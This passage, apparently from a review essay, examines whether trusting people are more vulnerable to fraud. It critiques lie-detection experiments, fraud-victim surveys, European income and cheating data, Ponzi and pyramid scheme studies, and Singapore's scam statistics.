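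Trusting people may need very little information to judge a stranger's generosity. Shinada, Yamagishi and Krasnow (2011) showed Japanese and American students five-second video clips of Japanese strangers. Hashimoto and colleagues report that high trusters were better at judging how generously those strangers had divided money.

### Lies in job interviews

Judging whether someone will share money differs from judging whether they are lying, which Carter and Weber (2010) tested directly in *Not Pollyannas*. They first asked 46 MBA students which of two equally able managers should interview job applicants after a run of costly dishonesty. One manager expected people to be honest and the other did not. Thirty-nine students chose the suspicious manager, mostly because they thought trusting people were gullible.

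For the main experiment, the researchers filmed other MBA students in mock interviews for a real job. They told some to answer truthfully throughout and others to tell at least three substantial lies to make themselves more attractive candidates. Each interviewee earned $20, plus another $20 if the interviewer believed them. From 16 videos, the researchers chose four honest interviews and four dishonest ones, preferring dishonest interviews with more and bigger lies. Twenty-nine participants aged 19 to 36 watched all eight videos and decided after each one whether the applicant had lied. They had answered Yamagishi and Kosugi's trust questionnaire several days earlier.

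| What Carter and Weber measured | Correlation with generalized trust |
|---|---|
| Liars correctly identified | 0.54 |
| Honest applicants correctly identified | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Overall accuracy | 0.53 |
| Confidence when judging liars | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Reported attention to voice | 0.61 |
| Reported attention to fidgeting | 0.43 |

In signal-detection terms, trust explained 24% of the variation in discernment (d′) and had no significant relation to the threshold for calling someone a liar. High trusters caught more liars, but not simply by accusing more people. Low trusters were somewhat more willing to hire the liars, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also as confident in their judgments as high trusters.

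The correlation of 0.54 is large and supports Yamagishi, but with only 29 participants, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.75. Each participant judged only four liars, so one lucky guess raised a score by 25 percentage points. Like Yamagishi's experiments, this one does not show whether trust or skill comes first.

The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with other research on lie detection. Carter and Weber cite a meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, in which people correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, and police officers and judges did no better than anyone else. Bond and DePaulo's later meta-analysis found that individuals differ very little in this ability, which leaves little variation for trust to explain.

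### Failed replications

In *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)*, Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024) registered their plan, then tested the claim again and varied how common lies were. According to the *Not Pollyannas* entry in FORRT's public atlas of replications, the replication failed, and neither trust nor the frequency of lies predicted accuracy or the tendency to believe people. Levine expected no effect on accuracy because of his truth-default theory, but registration limits how much that expectation could shape the analysis.

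*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* (2025) describes the replication differently. It agrees that trust had no relation to accuracy but reports that trusting people were more inclined to believe what they heard. If so, they would accept more lies along with more truths, as the threshold model predicts. Both descriptions contradict Carter and Weber's finding that trusting people are better at detecting lies.

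*Distrusting minds* also reports three new studies, with 679 participants in total, that tested whether trust makes people believe more. In the first, 265 adults in Britain answered questions about trust and later judged whether 37 statements were true, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature". The researchers had chosen statements that people found about equally easy to believe or doubt. Participants called 19 of them true on average, and trust made no detectable difference to that number, even though distrustful participants expected more people to lie to them. Two further studies added social cues and a courtroom setting. Across all three studies, the evidence strongly favoured no relationship between trust and belief.

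These participants had nothing to lose by believing a false statement about body temperature. Trusting and suspicious people might differ more in how they respond to a request for money. Still, the result counts against the idea that trusting people believe whatever they read.

Later research also failed to support a similar claim about personality and lie detection. Earlier studies had linked belief in a just world to poorer lie detection, but Markowitz (2026) found no such link among 176 students or 352 members of the public, according to FORRT's *Catching the liar as a matter of justice* entry. People may differ more in their readiness to believe than in their ability to detect lies. The British Psychological Society (BPS) describes a study in which some judges were more inclined than others to believe what they heard, while more confident judges were generally no more accurate.

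Part of the difficulty may be that trust is hard to measure. In *Two-Component model of general trust*, Yamagishi, Akutsu and colleagues write that questionnaires often fail to predict whether people will trust others in the laboratory. They argue that a good questionnaire should ask both whether people expect others to honour their trust and whether they want to be trusting. An imprecise questionnaire could hide a real effect, but it could not explain why small studies found large effects.

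Ito and Morinaga (2016), in *Effects of experimental procedures on lie recognition*, examined Levine's point that lie-detection experiments themselves make participants suspicious. If so, such experiments mainly compare how well trusting and distrustful people detect lies once they are already suspicious. They would miss any difference in how soon each group becomes suspicious during a real phone call.

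### How honest laboratory partners are

Trust usually pays in laboratory games because most partners are honest. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes a game in which one player can keep $10 or send it to an anonymous partner. The experimenter quadruples any money sent, and the partner either returns half of the $40 or keeps it all. About 75% of partners return half, so a player who sends the $10 gets back $15 on average. Players typically underestimate the share of partners who return money by 20 to 30 percentage points. In 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank, every group underestimated it by at least 15 points.

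Fetchenhauer and colleagues attribute people's pessimism about others' honesty to the one-sided feedback that Mercier described. In one experiment, participants watched 56 videos of partners and decided whether to send each one money. Some learned how every partner had behaved, some learned only about partners they had trusted, and others learned nothing. Only those who learned about every partner corrected their pessimism. This is direct evidence for Mercier's argument, but the experiment measured how many partners people expected to be honest, not whether they could tell which ones were.

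As in Butler's investment model, trusting is profitable only when enough partners are honest, so these results are not a reason to trust unexpected callers. Fetchenhauer and colleagues recommend conditional trust, which means being inclined to trust people while watching for signs that they are untrustworthy.

### Evidence that trust can mislead

Older adults may be worse at noticing such signs. Castle and colleagues (2012), in *Neural and Behavioral Bases of Age Differences in Perceptions of Trust*, asked older and younger adults to rate photographs of faces. Both groups rated trustworthy-looking faces similarly, but older adults rated untrustworthy-looking faces as more trustworthy and approachable than younger adults did. In brain scans, younger adults showed a stronger response to untrustworthy faces in the anterior insula, a region linked to gut feelings, while older adults' response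 was muted.

This looks like lower sensitivity to a warning cue rather than a general rise in trust. But the cue was a facial appearance that most people find untrustworthy, and a person who looks that way may be honest. The study also compared age groups, so it doesn't show that trusting people are easier to fool than less trusting people of the same age.

Research using gullibility questionnaires comes closer to testing how people respond to fraud. Teunisse and her colleagues, whose gullibility scale was unrelated to trust, also asked a sample of Americans to rate examples of scam emails. She reports for SPSP that people with higher gullibility scores found the emails much more persuasive and said they would be much more likely to reply. This supports Rotter's distinction, although participants who had already called themselves easy to scam may have been trying to answer consistently. Sending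 participants unannounced scam emails would be a stronger test.

The clearest evidence that trust can be exploited concerns trust in institutions. In *Misplaced Trust*, O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracín (2021) showed Americans false claims that a fictional virus was created as a bioweapon and that genetically modified food causes cancer. Only some versions contained scientific references. People who trusted science were more likely to believe the claims when they came with such references. A reminder to evaluate claims critically lowered belief, but a reminder to trust science did not.

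Trust worked here much as it does in an impersonation scam. Participants had good reason to trust science, and the references made a false claim look as if it came from science. The experiments do not show that participants would believe any stranger. Because the claims were false, a drop in belief could mean that the reminder helped people tell true claims from false ones or that it made them doubt everything.

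### Text, cloned voices and chatbots

Any skill trusting people have at detecting lies may depend on cues that AI removes or imitates. The high trusters in Carter and Weber's study reported paying attention to voices and fidgeting, but an email has neither, and a cloned voice need not sound nervous. A listener might even correctly recognise the warmth of a relative's voice and therefore trust a fraudster who has cloned it.

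Slepian and Ames (2016) found evidence that people come to behave as others expect from their appearance, which makes judgments from faces partly accurate. For example, someone whom everyone treats as honest may learn to act honestly. But a fraudster who uses an invented or copied face has not been shaped by how people respond to that face. The skill that helped with five-second clips of real people could therefore mislead viewers of a synthetic one.

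In three studies with 109, 88 and 144 participants, *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* reports that people detected lies better when they judged only how detailed a statement was. One of the studies compared written statements with videos. The method works when liars struggle to invent detail, but a language model can easily add names, dates and places to a false story. Detail would then be weak evidence that the sender was honest.

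The ability to revise an opinion after bad news should carry over to text better, since Kosugi and Yamagishi's participants were reading stories. A trusting person could still become suspicious quickly if a supposed bank demanded secrecy. But if AI removes every such warning, she has only her initial expectation to go on, and high trusters start out expecting others to be more trustworthy. None of the experiments described here tested trusting and suspicious people against a cloned voice or a chatbot, so the size of that disadvantage is unknown.

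## Surveys of fraud victims and their trust in others

Surveys of fraud victims cover real losses to criminals, which those experiments did not, so they can test more directly whether trusting people fall for fraud more often than suspicious people in the same country. However, most surveys measure trust only after the fraud, which may have changed how much victims trust others.

### Victims and non-victims

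*The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 151 people aged 61 to 88 in southern Ontario. All managed their own money, and none had been diagnosed with cognitive impairment. The questionnaire described 15 common frauds, including fake lottery prizes and callers posing as a grandchild in trouble, and 51 participants said they had been victims. Participants also answered a general question about whether other people are trustworthy and rated their trust in six groups, including family, neighbours and strangers.

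Victims and non-victims differed by 0.26 standard deviations on the general question and 0.16 on the combined ratings, but neither difference was statistically significant. The paper does not make clear whether high scores mean trust or distrust, so it is uncertain which group reported more trust.

A sample of this size can reliably detect only a fairly large difference. By the usual standard (an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level), the smallest detectable gap between 51 victims and 100 non-victims is

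2.8 × √(1/51 + 1/100) ≈ 0.48 standard deviations

The 95% confidence interval around the larger gap runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. A very large difference in trust is therefore unlikely, but the survey results are consistent with either a moderate difference or none.

The same participants differed more clearly in how they rated their own language, memory and attention, with victims scoring 0.65 standard deviations lower overall. Judges and colleagues write that a ten-point drop on this scale made a person about 11 times more likely to be a victim, but their odds ratio of 0.93 per point implies that such a drop only doubles the odds. Being scammed may also have led victims to rate their abilities lower.

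Judges et al. found only one earlier study of trust and fraud, in which victims of lottery fraud trusted others significantly less than the general population did.

Three recent surveys, of 625, 305 and 844 people, measured trust in strangers through economic choices instead of opinions. In each survey, this trust explained about 0.1% or less of the variation in financial exploitation, which included unpaid loans, overcharging and pressure to sign documents. The two larger surveys would probably have detected a correlation as small as 0.11. In all three, people who described themselves as easily persuaded or slow to notice signs of untrustworthiness reported more exploitation.

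*The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar finding, that credulity rather than general trust may make older people vulnerable online. Both results fit Rotter's distinction between trust and gullibility. But like Teunisse's scale, they rely on people's descriptions of themselves, which a past fraud may have changed.

### How fraud changes trust

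If fraud makes people less trusting, a survey taken afterwards can give the wrong answer. Imagine 1,000 people, half of them trusting. Over a year, fraudsters cheat 12% of the trusting people and 8% of the distrustful ones, so trust raises the risk by half. A third of the trusting victims then stop trusting people. A researcher who arrives at the end of the year finds the opposite pattern:

| | Trusting people | Distrustful people |
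|---|---|---|
| Number at the start of the year | 500 | 500 |
| Share who became victims | 12% (60 people) | 8% (40 people) |
| Number at the end of the year | 480 | 520 |
| Share who report being victims | 8% (40 people) | 12% (60 people) |

The lottery victims' low trust could have arisen in this way, or distrustful people could equally be easier to defraud, as Yamagishi's theory would predict. A single survey is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

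Interviewing the same people repeatedly can help researchers track how fraud affects trust. *Trust No More?* (Xia and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2012 to 2020 from the China Family Panel Studies, a nationally representative survey. Fraud significantly reduced victims' generalized trust for up to two years, after which it tended to recover. This timing is approximate, and the researchers call for more frequent interviews to measure it more precisely.

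If the loss of trust is temporary, it should distort surveys of fraud in the past year more than surveys covering a longer period, because many recent victims will still have low trust. Judges and colleagues counted any fraud since the age of 50, so many of the victims in their study had probably had time to recover. Reverse causation is therefore a weaker explanation for their null result than it would be for one from a survey of recent victims.

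Other evidence that victims lose trust is plentiful but less conclusive. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* (Bai, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of what happens to victims afterwards. Victims described becoming more suspicious, struggling to maintain relationships and quarrelling with their families. In several studies, distress was more closely linked to the sense of betrayal than to the amount of money lost. But the review lists only the Chinese panel study as longitudinal. The others, most of which surveyed people once or relied on interviews, cannot show how trusting the victims were before the fraud.

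Bai and colleagues also found that shame often keeps victims from telling anyone. Some victims will therefore appear in surveys as non-victims, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

People may become less trusting without losing money themselves. *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?* (2026) reports a preregistered online experiment in China in which negative information about other people's trustworthiness lowered generalized trust and had a stronger effect than positive information. News of a neighbour's loss might thus make non-victims warier too, which would narrow the gap in trust between them and victims.

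### Using freedom at work to isolate the effect of trust

Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, whose investment model predicts that trusting people lose more to cheats, used the European Social Survey to try to avoid the problem of reverse causation. Interviewers for the survey's second wave, in 2004–05, asked people in 26 countries how often they had experienced four kinds of dishonest dealing in the past five years. Butler and colleagues scored the answers from 0 for "never" to 4 for "five times or more", and had about 21,000 to 24,000 usable responses for each analysis.

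Ordinary regressions that adjusted for income, education, occupation, country and other characteristics linked higher trust with being cheated slightly less in all four cases. Butler and colleagues give three reasons to be cautious about this result. Being cheated may have lowered victims' trust, distrustful people may notice more of the cheating that happens to them, and some may count every disappointing purchase as cheating.

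They therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts trust and is connected with the outcome only through trust. They chose freedom at work, measured by three questions about how much control people had over their daily tasks, their pace and their organisation's policies. Managers give more freedom to trustworthy employees, and trustworthy people tend to assume that others are like themselves, so people with more freedom at work should be more trusting. A dishonest plumber, however, has no reason to treat a customer differently because of how much freedom she has at work.

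The estimate comes from dividing one association by another. For each extra point of freedom on the 30-point scale, trust was 0.0084 points higher and the score for cheating by banks was 0.006 higher. If trust is the only connection between the two, one point of trust raises the bank score by

0.006 / 0.0084 ≈ 0.7

The published figure, calculated without rounding, is 0.74. The sign reversed for all four kinds of cheating:

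| Kind of cheating | Average score (0–4) | Change per point of trust, ordinary regression | Change per point of trust, using freedom at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or insurer did not offer the best deal due | 0.5 | −0.02 | +0.74 |
| Second-hand goods soon proved faulty | 0.4 | −0.02 | +0.23 |
| Food seller hid the worse parts | 1.0 | −0.03 | +0.56 |
| Repairer overcharged or did needless work | 0.6 | −0.03 | +0.52 |

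These effects are very large. An increase in trust of one standard deviation, about 2.5 points, would raise the bank score by 1.85 points. Butler and colleagues describe this as 1.22 times the average, but they count "never" as 1, and if it is counted as 0, the increase is more than three and a half times the average. Moving from the bottom to the top of the trust scale would raise the score by 7.4 points, which is impossible because the maximum score is 4.

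An estimate this large suggests that freedom at work also affects reports of cheating in other ways, although no straight-line estimate is exact at the extremes. People with senior jobs may hire more builders, hold more insurance policies and be better at working out which deal their bank should have offered. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that skilled workers might recognise cheating more readily, which would inflate the estimates, and say that adjusting for education and income should at least partly correct for this.

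The study's additional checks, which also adjusted for industry, workplace size and whether people supervised others, give reason for doubt. The estimate for second-hand goods fell to 0.09 and was no longer significant, while the other three shrank but remained significant. Even after adjusting for trust, supervisors reported more cheating of every kind than other employees, so seniority seems to matter in its own right. The estimate that lost significance also concerns the kind of cheating that takes the least expertise to notice, because anyone can tell that a second-hand washing machine has broken down.

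The instrument's F-statistics are between 16 and 20, above the usual minimum of 10 for a strong instrument. This shows that freedom at work predicts trust, but not that it affects cheating only through trust. The method divides freedom's effect on cheating by its effect on trust, which is so small that the division multiplies any effect freedom has on cheating by other routes about 120-fold.

The reversal is still evidence that the ordinary negative correlation could hide a harmful effect of trust, but it does not establish that the effect exists or how large it is. The questions also concern everyday commerce in the mid-2000s, when the cheats were mostly real businesses dealing with their own customers. A trusting customer who never checks a plumber's bill might still hang up on a stranger who asks for her savings.

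### Trust and income

In the investment model, trusting people can lose more to cheats and still end up better off. Butler and colleagues examined this using the household incomes of 102,298 respondents from five waves of the European Social Survey. Income rose with trust up to about 7 on the 0–10 scale. People near the bottom of the scale had incomes about 14% lower than those at the peak, roughly the gap associated with a college degree. People who answered 10 had incomes 7.3% below the peak.

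Incomes were almost identical among people who answered 7, 8 or 9, then dropped sharply at 10, an answer that only about 2% of respondents gave. In countries with low average trust, the decline began earlier, at around 8. In a separate Swedish survey of 38,991 people between 1996 and 2009, incomes peaked at 9 and were 7.7% lower at 10. About 7% of Swedes answered 10, so the drop there does not depend on a few unusual people. The investment model predicts a later peak, like Sweden's, in a country where more people are honest.

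Trusting too little usually cost people more than trusting too much. Butler and colleagues estimate that a person in a country with average trust of 5 would earn most with a trust level of about 6.6. They also estimate that a tenth of Europeans lose more than 13% of their potential income by misjudging how much to trust others, typically because they are very distrustful and live among fairly trustworthy people. Trusting too little was especially costly in Denmark and Norway, while the two mistakes cost about the same in Greece and Turkey.

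Prosperity may also make people more trusting, in which case income would rise with trust even if trust did not increase income. Butler and colleagues point out that this could not explain why income drops at the highest levels of trust. They also tried to rule it out with another instrument, based on the trust of second-generation immigrants from the same country. If a Spaniard's trust was at the 10th percentile in Spain, they assigned him the 10th-percentile answer among the children of Spanish emigrants. This does not remove the problem, because his percentile depends on his own answer. If a pay rise made him more trusting, his instrument would rise as well.

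Income is also a poor measure of fraud losses. A retired teacher who sends her savings to someone posing as a police officer still receives the same pension. The results therefore bear on whether trusting people earn more during their working lives, but could miss the sudden losses that worry police forces.

### Trust in institutions

The fake officials who deceived June relied on her trust in the police and the central bank. DeLiema, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does One Size Fit All?*, looked for similar cases among 1,375 people in the United States and Canada who had reported scams to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Nearly half had ignored the scammer, while 719 had responded. Of those who responded, 307 lost money, with a median loss of $650.

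Among those who responded, people who thought the fraudster seemed "official" were more likely to lose money. This held for false opportunities such as fake investments, for threats such as bogus tax demands, and for sales of goods that did not exist. Only six participants had lost money to phishing (messages that imitate a trusted organisation to obtain personal information), too few to analyse.

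The finding is good evidence that an official appearance helps fraudsters. It is weaker evidence about which people are vulnerable, because "seemed official" may reflect the impostor's skill as much as the victim's attitude. Victims may also mention it afterwards to explain why they paid. And people can obey an institution without trusting it. One participant described a man who sounded like a sheriff's deputy and threatened immediate arrest. Someone who thinks the police are corrupt might pay him even faster than someone who trusts them.

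A later survey, *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025), measured attitudes to authority separately from any particular scam. The researchers questioned 3,087 American adults online in October 2023, of whom 19% had lost money to a scam in the previous 12 months. They expected more victims among people who believe in complying with authority. They also expected more among people who believe the world is just, since such people might be more trusting. Neither belief was related to losing money.

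Among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly that the world is unfair, 25% had lost money, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three quarters. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, the figures were 21% and 14%. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that people who see the world in absolute terms may explain away warning signs, but warn that the fraud itself may have changed participants' views. That possibility is hard to dismiss in a survey of recent victims, given what happened to trust in China.

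Confidence in banks was not a clear predictor of online fraud victimization in Malaysia. *Personal, environmental and behavioral predictors associated with online fraud victimization among adults* (Balakrishnan, Ahhmed and Basheer, 2025) reports surveys of 820 people and then another 629, most of them students. The surveys asked participants whether online banking is safe and whether they trusted their banks' safety mechanisms. The odds ratios were 1.01 and 1.06, where 1 means no relationship, and the confidence intervals exclude a large effect in either direction.

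However, the survey counted data breaches and identity theft as fraud, as well as scams. A customer's trust has little to do with whether criminals steal a company's database, so including such cases could make a real effect of trust on impersonation scams look smaller. Respondents might also trust a bank's security while doubting any caller who claims to work there.

The study reports that people who scored high on a group of items including "I tend to trust people easily" were more often fraud victims. The group also included "I am easily manipulated by others", which describes gullibility, so the result cannot be credited to trust alone. The direction of the result is also uncertain, because the paper states that it coded victims as 0 and non-victims as 1. With that coding, its positive coefficients would ordinarily mean that high scorers were victims less often. The result for banks is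 close to zero whichever coding was used.

### Trust compared with other predictors

None of these surveys measured trust, cognition, loneliness, knowledge and confidence in the same people before any fraud occurred. They also define fraud differently, so the following comparison is approximate.

| Characteristic | Relationship with fraud | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the particular scam | Up to 86% lower vulnerability (DeLiema and colleagues, 2022) | Victims may not remember earlier warnings |
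| Weaker cognition | Victims 0.65 standard deviations lower (Judges and colleagues) | Participants rated themselves afterwards |
| Loneliness | More responses or losses in three kinds of scam (DeLiema and colleagues, 2022) | Fraud may leave victims isolated |
| Overconfidence | More losses to threats among people who rated their financial competence highly (DeLiema and colleagues, 2022) | No such link for other kinds of scam |
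| Generalized trust | No clear difference (Judges and colleagues) | Fraud may lower victims' trust |

Knowing about a particular scam is the factor most strongly and consistently linked to avoiding it. In the survey of people who had reported scams, those who had already heard of the scheme were less likely to respond, whichever of the four kinds it was, and less likely to lose money to false opportunities and threats. This is a narrow kind of discernment that trusting people can acquire as easily as anyone else. It may protect people less well if AI lets fraudsters vary their stories faster than warnings can spread.

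Cognitive decline is the most common explanation for fraud against older people. Shang and colleagues report that more than 60% of studies on susceptibility give this explanation, although researchers have not reached a consensus. The same review found no evidence that older people are more common than others among victims of online fraud, which is surprising if decline is the main cause. Experience and caution may compensate for some of the decline. In the three surveys that measured trust in strangers, self-reported everyday cognitive decline explained between 3% and 8% of the variation in exploitation, a modest share but far more than trust explained.

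Loneliness seems to matter at different stages of different scams. Lonely people were more likely to respond to scams that offered false opportunities, but no more likely to lose money once they had responded. When the scam used threats, they were more likely both to respond and to lose money after responding. People who had nobody to discuss a threat or a purchase with were also more likely to pay. A second opinion may therefore help people when their own suspicion doesn't protect them, and trusting someone enough to ask for one could be protective.

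Balakrishnan and colleagues also name overconfidence as a predictor of fraud, but that result depends on the same uncertain coding. One of their three overconfidence items was "I will never fall victim as I am always careful", which people who know they have been victims are unlikely to endorse. The American and Canadian survey separates confidence from knowledge more clearly. Respondents with high financial literacy had fewer losses to false opportunities, while those with a high opinion of their own competence had more losses to threats.

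Trust might still matter in combination with these characteristics. A machine-learning analysis of 5,499 older people in China found that income, spending, education and age predicted fraud best, while generalized trust was among the weaker predictors. This ranking does not show whether trust raised or lowered the risk. Researchers could find out by measuring trust in one round of interviews and counting new frauds in the next, in a panel like Xia and colleagues'.

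## Comparisons of fraud across regions and countries

Comparing places can reveal an effect that surveys of individuals miss. If fraudsters seek out trusting populations, even people there who trust nobody will be approached more often. But trusting places also tend to be richer, and wealth affects fraud too, which makes the effect of trust hard to isolate.

### Ponzi schemes in American states

In a Ponzi scheme, the operator pays existing investors with money from new ones and calls the payments profits. *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) examines 376 schemes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The median scheme raised $14.7 million from 150 investors. The paper compares the number of schemes in each state with residents' answers to the General Social Survey on whether most people can be trusted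 and whether most people try to be fair.

The study's conclusion that Ponzi schemes are more common in trusting states is stronger than its statistics support. In the main model, which adjusts for population, income, education, age, religion and policing, a state one standard deviation more trusting than another had about 25% more schemes, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.13). Four further models each added a measure of local investment opportunities or of the number of journalists. The association with trust was significant at the usual 5% level in one of them, at a looser 10% level in two, and at neither level in the fourth. All five models link higher trust to more schemes, but they use the same 50 states and Washington DC, so their results are not independent evidence.

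Court documents rarely give victims' addresses, so Deason and colleagues assigned each scheme to the state where the SEC first filed its case. When they could find the fraudster's address, it was in that state 74% of the time. The investors could have lived anywhere, and 12% of schemes had victims abroad. The trust of a state's residents may therefore be a poor measure of how trusting the victims were.

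The filing location also helps explain the model's strongest predictor, which is whether a state has an SEC office. States with an office had about 4.6 times as many schemes as otherwise similar states. The model includes this variable in case an office deters fraud nearby. The SEC probably catches more of the fraud close to its staff, or opens offices where a lot of money changes hands.

The sample also omits many schemes. Of 24 cases listed in a legal reference book on Ponzi schemes, 11 are missing, either because the SEC never used the term in the documents examined or because its website does not mention them. An unknown number of other schemes never came to light. These could hide an effect of trust, because investors who trust the organiser may be slower to ask for their money back or complain. A state with high trust might then have more schemes but fewer prosecutions. If trusting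 people are instead more willing to go to the authorities, prosecutions would overstate how common fraud is in high-trust states.

The evidence on personal ties is firmer. Schemes lasted longer when the SEC described a tie of family, friendship, religion, ethnicity or profession between fraudster and victims, and when they targeted older people. Schemes advertised through the mass media lasted about 40% less time than others. But schemes with personal ties did not raise more money. Schemes that paid people to bring in investors raised about 60% more than others. Shared ties seem mainly to delay discovery, although investigators of a long-running scheme also have more victims to describe, and so more chances to record a tie.

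### Utah and affinity fraud

Utah had 16 of the schemes, or 5.6 per million residents, compared with about 1.2 per million nationally. Only Washington DC had a higher rate. Deason and colleagues connect this with affinity fraud, because many people in Utah belong to the same church, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

Utah also had an SEC office throughout the period, as did Washington, Colorado and Florida, the other places in the top four. Having an office cannot fully explain Utah's rate, which was more than twice Colorado's. In the main model, states with more religious adherents relative to their population had fewer schemes. Utah may still stand out because so many of its residents share one church, so a fraudster who gains a foothold there can reach much of the state through a single network.

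*Mechanisms of affinity fraud victimization*, by Dearden, Jasperson and Miller (2024), looked for the same process in individuals through an online survey of 1,030 people. Religious participants were more likely to choose to invest with someone who shared an affinity with them. Trust had a weaker association with that choice. Participants did not have any savings at risk in the survey.

One pyramid scheme, Fortune Hi-Tech Marketing, left a better record of its victims. Members paid about $300 to join and at least $130 a month to stay eligible for commissions, which they earned mostly by recruiting others. More than 98% lost money. After US regulators sued the company in 2013, a court-appointed receiver took over its membership data. *County trajectories of pyramid scheme victimization* (Greenman, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) used the data to trace 521,246 people across 3,083 counties. Unlike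 SEC prosecutions, these records do not depend on whether victims complained.

The scheme spread through people who knew one another. One leading recruiter, a Pentecostal preacher, called it a ministry. The official who led Montana's case against the company had heard the sales pitch from her brother.

Greenman and colleagues asked whether a rich social life in a place hinders such a scheme or helps it spread, and found evidence of both. Counties with higher voter turnout, more non-profit organisations and more civic associations were more likely to have little or no recruitment. Counties with turnout ten percentage points higher had roughly half the odds of belonging to the group where joining surged during the 2008 recession, rather than the group where people barely joined. Having more gyms was associated with more joining everywhere. Counties with the recession surge had more religious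 organisations and sports clubs, while two other groups of counties had more labour organisations. Poverty and related disadvantages predicted early adoption.

These variables measure the number of organisations and voters, not trust. Civic groups may connect people from different circles, who can pass on warnings, while close-knit groups may give recruiters a ready audience. The study did not test this explanation. It also covers only one company, which may have spread through gyms by chance.

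### A survey of 12 countries

Houtti, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting*, asked the same questions of 8,369 internet users in 12 countries, including Sweden, Romania and South Africa. On average, 15% of a country's respondents had lost money to a scam in the past year. The share was highest in South Africa, at 25%, and was 7% in South Korea. It tended to be lower in countries with higher national income per head (a correlation of −0.73).

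Social trust is generally higher in rich countries, so trusting countries may well have fewer victims. That would not show that trust protects them. Suppose trust has no effect on fraud at all but has a correlation of 0.7 with national income. Trust would then correlate with the share of victims at about

0.7 × (−0.73) ≈ −0.5

simply because both are related to income. A real but moderate harm from trust could disappear behind a correlation like this.

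The survey also separates exposure to scams from the rate of loss among people exposed, which is a closer measure of who complies. Few people in Sweden said that a scammer had targeted them, but a high proportion of those people lost money. This would fit a trusting population that encounters little fraud and is unprepared for it. But Mexico and Egypt showed the same pattern, and few Mexicans trust strangers. Across all 12 countries, exposure was almost uncorrelated with the rate of loss among those exposed (a correlation of 0.04), so inexperience with scams does not explain much of the difference in loss rates between countries.

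The loss rate among people exposed to fraud also depends on which attempts they notice and remember. If 10 people in 100 lose money and 40 others remember a failed attempt, the rate is 20%. If only 10 others remember one, the rate is 50%, though the same number of people lost money. Swedes would therefore seem more gullible if they deleted fraudulent texts and forgot them. The Swedish sample was also small, with 533 respondents. If 30% of them had been targeted, the loss rate would be based on about 160 people and have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

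Houtti and colleagues did not ask about trust, so their survey does not test whether trust correlates with fraud. Adding national trust scores from another survey would help only a little, because with 12 countries a correlation must reach almost 0.6 to be statistically significant. A proper test would need several dozen countries, identical questions about fraud, trust measured beforehand, and enough rich but distrustful countries to separate the effect of trust from that of wealth. None of the international figures discussed here comes from such a test.

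### Singapore

Singapore is a useful case because its police publish unusually detailed figures and its people have high confidence in the state but low trust in strangers. Losses reached a record S$1.1 billion in 2024, then fell to S$913.1 million in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). The force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) puts losses in the first half of 2026 at S$410.6 million, 17.9% less than in the same period of 2025.

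*The Scam Radar*, from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, ranks Singapore's scam losses per head among the highest in the world. Some published figures exaggerate these losses. Firstpost reports that Singaporeans lost $3,100 per person in 2023, more than any other nation. Across about six million residents, that would total over $18 billion, so the figure can only be an average per victim. Singapore's record losses in 2024 were roughly S$180 per resident.

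The main types of scam in the first half of 2026 differed enormously in what they cost each victim:

| Type of scam | Cases | Total lost (S$ million) | Average loss (S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 2,256 | 169.8 | 75,267 |
| Impersonation of government officials | 1,363 | 90.8 | 66,643 |
| Business email compromise | 262 | 57.3 | about 219,000 |
| Job offers | 2,247 | 34.9 | 15,534 |
| Phishing | 3,104 | 9.6 | 3,108 |
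| Online shopping | 3,865 | 8.3 | 2,160 |

Scams by false officials made up 8% of cases and 22% of losses. In 94% of them, the victim first heard from someone claiming to be from a bank, insurer or phone company, who passed the call to a supposed official, as happened to June. People aged 65 and over were the victims in 41% of these cases. Fraudsters used respected names in other scams too. Some investment scammers pretended to represent the National University of Singapore. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a firm's supplier or chief executive.

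The damage done by scammers posing as officials is the best evidence in these figures that institutional trust can be exploited, but fear also plays a part. Callers accuse their victims of money laundering, and ScamShield's *The Straits Times Column* describes a woman who sent almost $20,000 to fake police who threatened to detain her. As with the American victims who thought a scammer seemed "official", it is hard to tell whether people paid because they trusted the police or because they feared them.

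Changes over time are also inconclusive. In Singapore, cases of criminals impersonating officials rose from 1,504 in 2024 to 3,363 in 2025, then fell by 23% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Singaporeans' confidence in their government is unlikely to have changed that quickly, but criminals' methods and the authorities' countermeasures can. A steady level of institutional trust may still make impersonating officials profitable once criminals start doing it.

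Singaporean officials seldom blame trust. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *MHA COS 2025* (2025) lists "respect for authority" among the emotions that scammers exploit, along with greed and the desire for companionship, but calls these emotions universal. Goh, a junior home affairs minister, attributes scams to "human emotions and our lifestyles" in a speech to parliament, *Advancing the Whole-of-Society Effort to Fight Scams* (2026). Woon, who teaches law in Singapore, comes closer to the popular view that trust is to blame when he calls for a society that is "not naïve" in *Understanding the Scam Ecosystem*. He also points out that lawyers and police officers fall for scams despite knowing about them.

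### The Nordic countries

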